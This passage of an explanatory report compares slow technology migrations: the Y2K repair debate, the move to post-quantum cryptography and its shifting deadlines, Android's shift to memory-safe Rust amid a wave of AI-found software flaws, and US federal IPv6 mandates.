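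Both sides therefore agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Quiggin accepted that critical systems needed vigorous repair, and Thomas accepts that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat, with some refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. They disagree about how much of the money went on systems that mattered, and nobody collected the figures to settle this. Australia's official account of its programme, which had cost an estimated A$12 billion, ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs and benefits. The evidence is good enough to conclude that large financial and industrial systems needed repair and that much of the checking of small devices was unnecessary, but not to determine what share of the $100 billion was wasted.

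### Why the quiet result looked like waste

Outsiders saw a huge bill followed by an ordinary day, and most of the people who could explain the connection had been paid to do the work. Koskinen had expected from the start that people would ask what the fuss had been about if all went well, and who was in charge if it went badly.

Managers usually get too little credit for prevention, but the Year 2000 fault gave them an incentive to act early. Everybody knew the date and understood the fault, so it would have been obvious whom to blame for a breakdown on New Year's Day. Quiggin points out that a manager who argued for waiting to fix things until they failed risked taking the blame for any breakdown, while one who checked everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened. The threat of lawsuits added to the pressure, especially in English-speaking countries, which Quiggin thinks is one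 reason they spent so much more than others. This pressure got the critical repairs done on time, but it also led to excessive checks, such as inspections of refrigerators.

A record of failed tests would have been the best answer to the sceptics. BP's consultants found an error that would have seriously disrupted its oil platforms, and BP told them that this discovery alone justified the whole programme. Few companies published such findings, because they had nothing to gain from advertising their faults. Even after the date had passed, the Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described incidents in several of those countries. Quiggin observes in *Y2K*, written 25 years later, that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

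## Moving to post-quantum cryptography

The Year 2000 repairs had a fixed deadline, but nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break today's cryptography. People therefore had to choose the deadlines for this migration, and since 2024 they have brought those deadlines forward by years, although nobody has reported an attack.

### What a large quantum computer would break

A browser and a website that have never been in contact must first agree on a secret key over a connection others can watch. They use public-key cryptography, in which each side publishes one number and keeps a related one secret. The method is safe only while nobody can work out the private number from the public one. In RSA, which dates from 1977, the public number is the product of two large primes, and an attacker would have to find those primes. Elliptic-curve methods, which most websites now use to agree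 on keys, rely on a different mathematical problem.

Peter Shor's algorithm solves both problems. The number 15 shows how it factors. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 49, and the numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5, which gives the two primes. With the numbers in real use, the pattern is so long that no ordinary computer could find where it repeats. A quantum computer can process an enormous number of powers together and make the wrong answers cancel out, which leaves the length of the pattern. A similar search breaks elliptic-curve cryptography.

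Once two computers share a key, they encrypt their traffic with methods such as AES, which quantum computers would weaken much less. The migration therefore mostly concerns how computers agree on keys and how they prove identity with signatures.

An eavesdropper who records a whole connection today, including the key agreement, could later use a quantum computer to work out the key and decrypt the traffic. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives medical records and government secrets as examples of what is at risk. Upgrading next year will not protect this year's messages, because whoever recorded them still has a copy, as *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out.

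Signatures are different because a browser checks them when it connects. Someone who can forge a bank's signature in 2035 cannot go back and impersonate the bank in 2026. While a quantum computer that can forge signatures is far off, new signatures add only effort, as Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged. Once one exists, the damage could be worse than a leak of old messages. An attacker would need only one old key that a system still trusts, and could use it to log in remotely or disguise malicious code as a software update.

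### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca gave planners a test for whether they are starting in time. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration will take, and *z* the years until someone has a quantum computer that can break the old methods. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

The table assumes that migration takes five years. It shows how long an organisation can wait before starting, or how late it already is, under three guesses about when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption.

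| What needs protection | *x* | *x* + *y* | Machine in 15 years | Machine in 9 years | Machine in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 20 | 25 | 10 years late | 16 years late | 21 years late |
| Business plans | 2 | 7 | 8 years to spare | 2 years to spare | 3 years late |
| Website signatures | 0 | 5 | 10 years to spare | 4 years to spare | 1 year late |

The hospital is already late in replacing its encryption under every forecast, so the date when quantum computers can break it affects only how many records are exposed. Whether the website needs to do anything about its signatures this decade depends on that date. A shorter forecast therefore makes replacing signatures much more urgent but hardly changes the already strong case for replacing encryption.

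Some signatures belong in the first row of the table. A satellite or a factory controller may run for twenty years and check its software updates against a key built into the hardware, so in practice its *x* is 20. Hurst advises buyers to ask how a device's maker would change the algorithm. It is better to learn before signing the contract that the change would require a new circuit board.

The inequality needs a single value for *z*, but the true value is unknown. A planner who uses the middle of the experts' forecasts accepts an even chance of being late, so an organisation with a lot to lose should use a date near the early end.

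### From a theorem to a standard

Shor published his quantum algorithm for breaking widely used public-key cryptography in 1994, but for years there was little pressure to find a replacement because quantum computers hardly existed. In 2016 NIST opened a competition in which anyone could submit an algorithm or attack the submissions. By July 2022 it had chosen four, and in August 2024 it published three of them as standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

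Goldberg and Voci, in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, stress that largely European cryptographers created ML-KEM, although an American agency ran the contest. Both ends of a connection have to use the same method, so a standard that other governments distrusted could have split the internet. This happened on a small scale with IPsec, a protocol companies use to link their private networks. Without a common standard, equipment makers shipped post-quantum versions that could not work together, which Goldberg and Voci say delayed the migration by years. The engineers responsible for web connections agreed on a single method, and it spread quickly.

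### Deadlines that moved without an attack

| Announced | By whom | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | White House | Federal migration complete by 2035 |
| November 2024 | NIST, in a draft | Old methods discouraged by 2030 and banned by 2035 |
| March 2026 | Google | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Cloudflare | 2029, including signatures |
| June 2026 | White House | Most sensitive federal systems: key agreement by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
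| December 2026 | Cloudflare | 2027 |

The biggest reason for the changes before December was a fall in the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA encryption. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make frequent errors. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million of these qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than one million qubits running for less than a week.

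At the end of March 2026, Google announced a much faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. On the same day, the company Oratomic estimated that a machine built from neutral atoms could break P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, with only 10,000 qubits. Much of the saving came from error correction, in which many physical qubits act as one reliable qubit. According to Cloudflare, superconducting machines that connect each qubit only to its neighbours typically need about a thousand physical qubits for each reliable one. Oratomic's machine would need three or four, because neutral atoms can move around and interact with distant ones.

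These figures, which range from 20 million down to 10,000, concern different keys and different kinds of machine, so they do not show one steady fall. The first neutral-atom computers would probably break keys slowly, and nobody has yet shown that any of the designs can grow to the necessary size.

Outsiders could not fully check the new results either. Google kept its algorithm secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince others that one has something without revealing it. Oratomic also left out important details. No one had broken a real key, so the results fell short of a demonstration like the MD5 forgery. Yet Cloudflare brought its target forward within about a week, and it attributes Google's 2029 date to the same advances. Cloudflare and Google had both been preparing for years, which probably helped them move quickly.

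The White House followed on 22 June with the executive order "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks". Its deadlines cover "high value assets", such as databases of federal employees' records, and systems whose failure could cause deaths or severe financial damage. Classified and military systems have separate deadlines between 2030 and 2033. The order cannot bind hospitals, banks or state governments.

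It may still reach them through suppliers. The order tells the officials who write federal purchasing rules to propose requiring contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030, a year before agencies must finish replacing their digital signatures. Goldberg and Voci, who write for Cloudflare, a company that sells to the government, expect this to be the order's most influential part, because companies that build products to federal requirements sell the same products to everybody else. However, earlier federal technology mandates have had mixed results.

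Goldberg and Voci also found that the order requires agencies to "transition" their systems without defining the word. An agency could add the new encryption but leave the old version switched on, and an attacker able to interfere with a connection could then force it back to the old encryption.

NIST finished its guidance, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. It sets out which methods federal users must abandon. After 2030 it deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so agencies may then use them only at their own risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). The ban on quantum-vulnerable cryptography after 2035 stands (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

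The timetable is tight. Pogorelec reports that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years, and the end of 2030 is a little over six years after the standards were published. NIST conceded that the deadlines "leave little margin" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for their critical government systems, so no large ally is moving much more slowly than the US.

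### Encryption by default

By mid-2026, two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, but almost none of the users had chosen it. In 2022, two years before the standards were final, Cloudflare switched it on for every site it serves. Google made it the default in desktop Chrome in April 2024, and Apple added it to iPhones in September 2025.

A default could have such a large effect because the change is harmless when the other side is not ready. A browser offers the new method alongside the old one at the start of a connection. If the website supports the new method, they use it. Otherwise they fall back on the old one and the page loads as usual. Any browser and website that have both upgraded are immediately protected against someone recording their traffic now and decrypting it later with a quantum computer, whatever others do. In the earlier example of ten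 firms exchanging messages, the first adopter gained nothing. Chrome and Cloudflare did not face that problem for long, because Chrome accounted for a large share of browser traffic and Cloudflare for a large share of website traffic. The new method also adds only about a kilobyte of data in each direction.

Progress is slower where no browser maker can change the settings for everyone. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, classes web browsers, web servers and cloud platforms as products in which post-quantum cryptography is widely available, and tells buyers to choose only products that support it in those categories. It lists routers, firewalls, email servers and databases as still in transition. Even for websites, Cloudflare's figure covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Whether the connection from Cloudflare to the site's own server uses post-quantum cryptography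 depends on the site's owner.

### Why signatures have barely begun

The size of post-quantum signatures and keys is part of the reason for the delay. Regenscheid's (2026) slides for NIST give the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, a public key of 1,312 bytes and a signature of 2,420. An elliptic-curve key or signature takes 64 bytes. A browser opening a website typically receives five signatures and two public keys, which prove the site's identity and show that its certificate appears in public logs. These add up to 448 bytes with elliptic curves and 14,724 with ML-DSA. A server can usually send only about 14,600 bytes before waiting for the browser to reply, so the new signatures could delay the start of many connections. Regenscheid expects more trouble in settings with little bandwidth, such as satellite navigation and messages between vehicles.

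Google and Cloudflare are working on a remedy called Merkle Tree Certificates. The issuer signs certificates in batches rather than one by one, and browsers collect each batch's signature in advance. A website then needs only a short proof to show that its certificate belongs to the batch. For a batch of a million certificates, the proof is 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The website must still send one key and one signature, which bring the total to about 4,400 bytes. As of April, Cloudflare planned to support these certificates for its visitors by the middle of 2027.

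Even with smaller signatures, certificate issuers, browsers, websites and the companies that keep the public logs would all have to change. The new encryption required changes only at the two ends of a connection.

A website also gains nothing by being first to switch to post-quantum certificates, as with SHA-2. While browsers still accept the old kind, a forged one works even against a site that has switched. Browsers can't reject the old certificates until nearly every site has a new one. Cloudflare suggests a partial solution, in which a site tells browsers to accept only post-quantum certificates from it on later visits. After switching off the old methods, operators must also replace every password and access token that passed through the vulnerable system.

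### A warning without details

The move to post-quantum encryption could rely on gatekeepers and defaults. The move to post-quantum signatures lacked urgency until US agencies warned in December 2026 about discoveries by AI companies. The NSA urged operators of classified and military systems to speed up but named no algorithm.

Specialists tried to infer the rest from the NSA's technical advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, noted that the list of methods for operators to track down includes P-256 and its close relatives but not RSA, and concluded that these smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than anyone had thought. Valsorda reasoned that the attack presumably runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a threat only if somebody had also made great progress in building a quantum computer. The NSA also accepted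 a combination of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against, apparently because that version is the most widely available.

Hurst, who has long experience of such migrations, was less sure, because the NSA had already been recommending RSA and larger curves and its list might have looked the same without a new attack. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source said P-256 was broken, with the reminder that cryptographers use the word more loosely than other people. They call an algorithm broken once an attack takes less computation than its designers promised, even if nobody has the computing power to carry it out. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised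 businesses to hurry.

If Valsorda is right, the time until P-256 is broken (the *z* in Mosca's inequality) has shrunk without any change in quantum computing, and website signatures go from the lowest priority to the highest. If Hurst is right, the NSA was mainly trying to get a slow change into contracts and budgets. The British authorities did not shorten their timetable. They still ask operators of critical systems to finish the most important work by January 2031 and recommend a measured approach for most other users.

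Anyone could check the forged MD5 certificate, but only the companies and officials the government had briefed knew the basis for this warning. The secrecy protects people who have not yet upgraded, but those who were not briefed have to decide how far to act on trust and cannot judge how much to spend.

### The case against hurrying

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thinks the threat from quantum computers is overblown. In 2025 he and Stephan Neuhaus published a paper that used a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog to reproduce the records for factoring numbers with quantum computers. The dog had learned to bark three times, which was enough to "factor" 15 and 21 because 3 is a factor of both. Gutmann and Neuhaus argued that researchers had set the larger records by choosing numbers that were easy to factor anyway or by using the known answer to simplify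 the calculation.

Gutmann also objects to making the move a priority, arguing that attackers seldom break cryptography because it is easier to steal a password or exploit a programming error. This is well supported. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites IBM for the claim that human error causes most data breaches. Even Valsorda, who urges operators to hurry, allows that flaws letting an attacker run code on a machine may matter more.

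The usual reply is that the records are unimpressive but are a poor measure of how close builders are to a useful machine, because a quantum computer has to correct its own errors before it can factor any number of useful size. Cloudflare prefers to track hardware, error correction and algorithms separately, since an advance in one multiplies the effect of advances in the others. It argues that dismissing the danger requires believing that every competing design will fail. That is a fair point about the long run, but it doesn't establish the dates of 2029 or 2030, which depend on engineers scaling up machines that nobody has yet scaled.

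The sceptics' argument about priority is weaker for encryption than for signatures. Where the new encryption arrives with a browser update, refusing it saves almost nothing, and a message recorded under the old encryption can't be protected later. Replacing signatures takes years of skilled work that could go into fixing known flaws. Before December, an ordinary firm with short-lived data could reasonably have put signatures well down its list. The AI companies' discoveries weaken the case for waiting, because they give firms a reason to leave the old methods even if no one ever builds a quantum computer that can break them.

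### Choosing a replacement that fails

Migrating early is also risky, because researchers have had less time to find flaws in new algorithms. Rainbow, a signature method, had reached the final round of NIST's competition when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 how to recover one of its keys in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a key-agreement method attractive for its small keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. An organisation that had replaced RSA with SIKE would have been vulnerable immediately, whereas the quantum threat to RSA was still some years away.

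Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on live browser connections in 2019. They ran it together with a conventional method, so an attacker had to break both, and the traffic stayed protected when SIKE was broken. Most post-quantum encryption on the web now works the same way, combining ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method. NIST's guidance allows federal agencies to use such hybrids, which require extra computation.

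The temptation to choose too early is strongest for signatures, because the approved ones are so large. NIST opened a further competition to find alternatives, and HAWK looked promising because its signatures take 555 bytes, less than a quarter of the size of ML-DSA's smallest. It reached the second round in October 2024 but has since been withdrawn. A manufacturer that had built HAWK into chips to save space would have to migrate again, and might have to replace the chips.

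ML-KEM and ML-DSA have survived years of public attack, but both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A serious advance against lattices could therefore weaken both the new key exchange and the new signatures. Anthropic's result of late 2026 was an advance of this kind, though a theoretical one. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers found the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Valsorda took some comfort from the result, since it suggests that AI labs have been attacking the new standards and that this is the best they have found.

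Engineers try to limit the damage from a wrong choice by building systems in which they can replace an algorithm without redesigning everything else, which they call cryptographic agility. Goldberg and Voci wanted the White House to require it, because the June order specifies the algorithms agencies must adopt but does not require anyone to make the next change easier.

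## Moving to memory-safe languages

Changing an encryption method means replacing only one component of a program, but memory errors can be anywhere in the code. Removing the risk entirely would mean rewriting billions of lines of working code, which few companies can afford. Google's experience with Android suggests that companies can remove most of the risk without rewriting all that code.

### How a program reads past its own data

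Suppose a C program sets aside eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name, and the user's four-digit PIN happens to be stored in the next four bytes. The buffer's positions are numbered 0 to 7. If someone asks the program to display 12 characters of the name, it displays the name and then the PIN, because C treats position 8 as the byte eight places after the start, whatever that byte holds. Heartbleed was an error of this kind. An attacker who can also write past the end of the buffer may be able to change the PIN, or take over the machine by altering the data that controls what the program does next.

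C and C++ permit this because checking every access takes time. In Rust, a buffer is stored with its length. The program compares each position with that length before reading, so a request for position 8 stops it with an error, which is a nuisance but keeps the PIN secret.

A length check does not prevent another common error, use after free. A program releases a piece of memory but keeps its address, then reads from that address after another part of the program has stored something else there. Rust prevents this by giving every piece of memory one owner. The program releases the memory when the owner is finished, and the compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, rejects any code that could use the address afterwards.

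Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, do not fit Rust's memory-safety rules. Programmers can lift some of the rules inside a block marked "unsafe", and much of Rust's own standard library depends on such blocks. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how an AI tool at Microsoft found errors in the library that could break Rust's memory-safety guarantees even for programmers who never used an unsafe block. Some arose because the library relied on user-supplied code behaving correctly. People therefore still have to check a small part of the code by hand.

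### Seventy per cent of serious flaws

Memory errors account for roughly 70 per cent of serious flaws in large C and C++ codebases. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, by 21 specialists from universities and industry, reports that they have made up about two-thirds of critical flaws for more than two decades. The affected products include Windows, Linux, Android, iOS and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google calls 70 per cent the industry norm and says memory flaws tend to be more severe than others and easier to exploit remotely.

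People often quote the figure too broadly. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) presents it as a share of all software vulnerabilities, but the counts come from operating systems, browsers and similar products. A company that writes mainly Java or Python would find far fewer memory errors in its own code, although the software that runs Java and Python programs is often written in C or C++.

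### Why nobody blames the language

When attackers exploit a memory error, the software's maker fixes the faulty code and tells customers to update. The public learns the product's name and perhaps the flaw's. The 21 specialists trace the damage from the Morris worm to recent ransomware and estimate that even a small number of major incidents has cost billions of dollars. But each incident had its own patch, and once customers installed it, the matter seemed closed.

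The maker bears little of that cost and, as the specialists point out, can truthfully say that it follows normal industry practice. While engineers are moving a product to a safer language, they are not adding features that customers ask for. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a product's code is, so they cannot reward the maker for improving it.

A gatekeeper cannot simply refuse programs written in memory-unsafe languages. Browsers could reject every SHA-1 certificate from a certain day because a website could get a replacement within hours. A phone maker that refused all C and C++ programs would have to replace its own operating system, which contains code in those languages.

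### What Google changed in Android

Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Google says it did so because memory flaws were becoming more costly and complex to deal with, so the pressure came from a steady stream of repairs that Google itself had to pay for. The team left most of the old C and C++ in place, except for bug fixes, and worked on making it run together with the new code.

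Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019, 24 per cent in 2024 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for the whole of 2024, so the share did not fall merely because other kinds of flaw became more common. Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages then.

The improvement came so quickly because flaws are concentrated in new code. People find and fix them over time, and the number remaining falls roughly exponentially. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the share still present after t years is:

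e^(−t/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, the figure Google used in a simulation, about 37 per cent of the original flaws remain after two and a half years and 13.5 per cent after five, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A 2022 study of open-source projects found that flaws lasted longer, which lowers the ratio to 3.4.

Suppose new C++ has 1,000 memory flaws per million lines, and a team can either rewrite a million lines of five-year-old C++ in Rust or write its next million lines in Rust. The rewrite removes about 135 to 290 flaws, depending on how much lower the flaw density is in five-year-old code. Writing the new code in Rust prevents nearly all of the 1,000, and the team had to write that code anyway.

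Google simulated a codebase that doubled every six years while its new code moved to memory-safe languages over ten years. The amount of unsafe code kept growing for a while, but by the end the number of memory flaws had dropped sharply. Android did better than the simulation, possibly because its engineers were also making the remaining unsafe code safer.

Google rewrites old code where the risk justifies it. In Chromium, for example, it has replaced the components that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, all of which process untrusted input.

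### Comparing Rust with C++

By 2025 Android's engineers were writing enough of both languages for Vander Stoep to compare them:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Memory flaws per million lines | 0.2, against about 1,000 |
| Changes that engineers later had to withdraw (medium and large changes) | About a quarter as many |
| Time in code review | About 25 per cent less |
| Revisions before approval | About 20 per cent fewer |

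The first row is the most striking and the least certain. The figure for Rust rests on one flaw in about 5 million lines, the near miss that Google caught before release. Most of Android's Rust is young, so people have had less time to find its flaws, whereas the figure for C and C++ draws on a long history. But even if Android's Rust held a hundred times as many flaws as anyone has found, it would have 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.

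The comparison is also relevant to the worry that unsafe blocks undo Rust's benefits. Unsafe blocks make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines. If those lines had memory flaws at the same rate as C, they would contain about 200.

The other rows do not have this problem, but they come from a non-randomised comparison. Google compared changes of similar size, and many of the engineers worked in both languages. It could not rule out that teams chose Rust for cleaner, newer components while C++ changes more often meant altering old code that nobody fully understood, which would cause more trouble in any language. Early users of Rust may also have been unusually keen or skilled. A trial that randomly assigned similar tasks to each language could show how much of the difference comes from Rust. It would have to run outside Google to show whether a company with less money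 for testing and training could expect the same results.

The fall in Android's memory-safety flaws is stronger evidence because it lasted six years and matched the mathematical prediction for ageing code.

### A safeguard that pays for itself

If Google's figures hold elsewhere, a memory-safe language changes the calculation that leads firms to refuse safeguards. The firm in the earlier example turned down a $3 million safeguard because it would save the firm only $1 million in expected losses. If the safeguard also saved the firm more than $2 million by reducing withdrawn changes and rework, the firm would buy it even if it ignored everyone else's losses. Vander Stoep says security improvements have usually slowed development, while this one sped it up.

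However, the savings take time to arrive. Engineers first have to learn the language and connect it to existing code. Review times for Rust improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, four or five years after the change of direction, and Vander Stoep tentatively attributes the improvement to the team's growing experience. A manager under pressure to deliver this year's product would see mostly the extra work, as in the capability trap that Repenning and Sterman describe. A firm that maintains an old product and writes little new code would also save much less.

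### Roadmaps that nobody counted

Government pressure began after Google had changed course. The NSA published guidance on memory safety in April 2023. That December, CISA released *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (CISA, 2023) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, the UK and New Zealand. The report asked software makers to publish plans for eliminating memory flaws from their products, and it appealed to senior executives as well as engineers. In 2024 the White House published its own report calling for memory-safe languages.

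CISA and the FBI set a date for this request in their guidance on bad security practices, which they updated in January 2025. Makers of existing products in memory-unsafe languages were to have a roadmap by 1 January 2026. TechRepublic's headline, *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, exaggerated this, since a company could comply by publishing a plan. The guidance was voluntary (CISA, 2025) and aimed mainly at companies whose software supports critical infrastructure.

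Nobody appears to have published a count of the companies that met the date. The nearest figure is for CISA's broader Secure by Design Pledge, which does not commit companies to a new language. About 70 companies had signed it by early May 2024, and the total later passed 180, according to ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge*.

The missing count is a weakness in the policy. Report cards on the Year 2000 repairs exposed any department that had done nothing, but a software company without a roadmap in January 2026 faced no grade and no fine. Lawyers may eventually supply some pressure. *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) reports that people who follow the guidance saw it as a possible basis for making software companies liable for bad practices.

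The guidance may still have helped engineers persuade their managers. But it cannot explain Android, the best-documented success, which changed direction about four years before the NSA issued its advice.

### The case for keeping C++

The most practical objection is cost. The 21 specialists want change but accept that replacing all the existing C and C++ is probably impossible. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, an engineer at Microsoft, announced a goal of eliminating every line of both languages from the company by 2030, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month. According to The Stack, Hunt then clarified that Microsoft was not about to rewrite Windows in Rust using AI. Google argues that a company can stop adding unsafe code and let the old code improve with age. That would avoid most of the expense, though the company would still have to retrain its programmers.

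Others would rather make C++ safer. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created the language, has proposed "profiles", sets of rules that a compiler would enforce on code that opts in. Programmers could keep their skills and most of their code. The specialists count memory-safe subsets of C++ among the acceptable solutions, if their rules exclude memory errors. A subset strict enough to do that would require changing much existing code, which reduces its advantage over a new language.

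Hardware can also provide protection. In a design called CHERI, every address carries limits that the processor checks, so reading position 8 of the eight-byte buffer fails even in C. The specialists consider this protection as strong as Rust's, and they want buyers to demand memory safety but let makers choose how to achieve it. However, CHERI needs new processors, which few products contain.

Most protections already in use are weaker. Memory tagging, for example, labels each block of memory and stops a program that uses an address with the wrong label. With 16 labels, a random guess succeeds about one time in 16. Makers have added such measures for years, and researchers have searched for errors by fuzzing, or feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. Google (2024) reports that one fuzzing service helped fix more than 8,800 flaws in 850 open-source projects. Yet the specialists say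 that memory flaws have kept appearing at a roughly constant rate for over two decades.

The older protections are still useful after a move to memory-safe languages. Android's near miss was a write past the end of a buffer in an unsafe block, and the memory allocator had placed inaccessible memory around the buffer, which turned the error into a crash. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, a Google talk, Rebert (2026) accepts that parts of operating systems and many shared libraries will remain in C and C++ even after a big rewrite. That code will still need the older protections.

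Critics of Rust also point to the flaws reported in Rust software. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, argues that comparing totals for the two languages is misleading because their communities treat potential flaws differently. Rust programmers consider a library faulty if ordinary Rust code can corrupt memory by calling it, even if no real program does so. Almost any C library will corrupt memory when called incorrectly, but C programmers usually blame the caller.

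### More flaws, cheaper rewrites

In 2026 every software maker faced a version of the problem that had prompted Google to act in 2019. After Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April, AI systems began to find flaws faster than organisations could fix them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in one monthly update, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches.

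Some of the flaws were in code that people had already searched hard. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes radare2, a free software-analysis tool that the programmer known as pancake maintains as a hobby. Pancake had fuzzed its more than a million lines of code for years and fixed everything an OpenAI tool had found earlier in 2026. Anthropic's scanner then produced 372 further reports, and pancake found no false alarms among them.

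That result complicates the argument for leaving old code alone. Estimates of how long flaws survive are based on the flaws people have found, so old code may contain more flaws than the estimates imply. But the same tools let maintainers remove old flaws much faster than before. If maintainers can keep up, old C code will soon be safer than ever and the case for rewriting it will be weaker, although new C code will still introduce new errors.

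So far the flood has mainly produced patching. In an abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, the security expert Melissa Hathaway blames decades of rushed software but calls mainly for faster repairs, better coordination and automated fixes. The rush to patch may have caused outages at Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase in November. Staff installing hundreds of updates have little time to learn Rust. Hendrix and Faler also cite a report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the flood of patches has peaked. If it has, the pressure would ease before most companies had changed anything.

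AI has also made rewriting cheaper. Google used it to translate giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, into Rust, and checked the translation with differential fuzzing, which feeds the same random inputs to both versions and compares the outputs. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version ran as fast as the old one but that people still had to supervise the translation. GitHub, the code-hosting company, used AI agents to produce 800,000 lines of Rust for its programming assistant. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the project would not have been affordable before. Niko Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, thinks Rust suits AI agents particularly well, though as one of the language's designers Matsakis is not neutral. One likely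 advantage is that the compiler rejects many mistakes, so an agent can correct them before anybody runs the program.

C is hard to translate into Rust because C code can leave out information that Rust needs. A C function may receive only the address of a buffer, without its length or any indication of which part of the program should release it. Rust code must specify both, so the translator has to work them out from the rest of the program. *&inator* (2026) focuses on translating such interfaces correctly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding AI tools for C-to-Rust translation more broadly, and Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, is funding a three-year doctorate on it, according to *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (Rudra, 2026).

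These projects show that large rewrites are becoming possible, but nobody appears to have measured whether the industry as a whole is leaving C and C++ faster than before the flood. Arie van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, doubts that automated translation will soon help the organisations that run tax, payment and social security systems. Microsoft probably has extensive automated tests that can show whether a translated program still behaves like the original, but many older organisations would have to write such tests before they could trust the translation.

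## How well mandates and disclosure rules work without an incident

CISA's request for memory-safety plans was voluntary, and nobody counted who complied. The US government has also set compulsory technology deadlines for its own agencies, and auditors and researchers measured the results. Agencies missed most of the deadlines by a wide margin, but they did better when someone regularly checked their progress.

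### Two decades of IPv6 deadlines

IPv4, the older system for addressing devices on the internet, has about four billion addresses, and the central stock ran out in 2011. Its replacement, IPv6, dates from 1998 and has more addresses than anyone could use. IPv6 is only partly a safeguard, since its main purpose is to supply addresses. But running both systems makes a network harder to manage and gives attackers more to exploit, so the government wants agencies to switch IPv4 off. It set compulsory deadlines, and no incident pushed agencies to meet them.

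The White House budget office, OMB, told agencies in August 2005 to have their networks using IPv6 by 2008. In 2010 it set new deadlines of 2012 for public servers and 2014 for internal programs. In November 2020 it ordered agencies to run 20 per cent of their devices on IPv6 alone by the end of September 2023, 50 per cent a year later and 80 per cent by September 2025.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) checked the first of these targets at the US tax agency, the IRS. TIGTA's *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements in Its Transition* (2024) reports that 28 of more than 200,000 devices ran on IPv6 alone. Staff had taken 18 of the 28 offline because of communication problems, and the other ten were in development or testing. The IRS had instead pursued its own target of making 85 per cent of its devices able to use both IPv6 and the older IPv4. Goldberg and Voci fear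 that agencies will likewise add post-quantum encryption while leaving the old encryption on.

The IRS answered that it could not drop IPv4 while taxpayers and outside partners still relied on it. This bootstrapping problem explains only part of the delay. OMB (2020) had accepted that public services might need IPv4 at the edge of the network for some time, but pointed out that agencies could still move everything behind that edge to IPv6.

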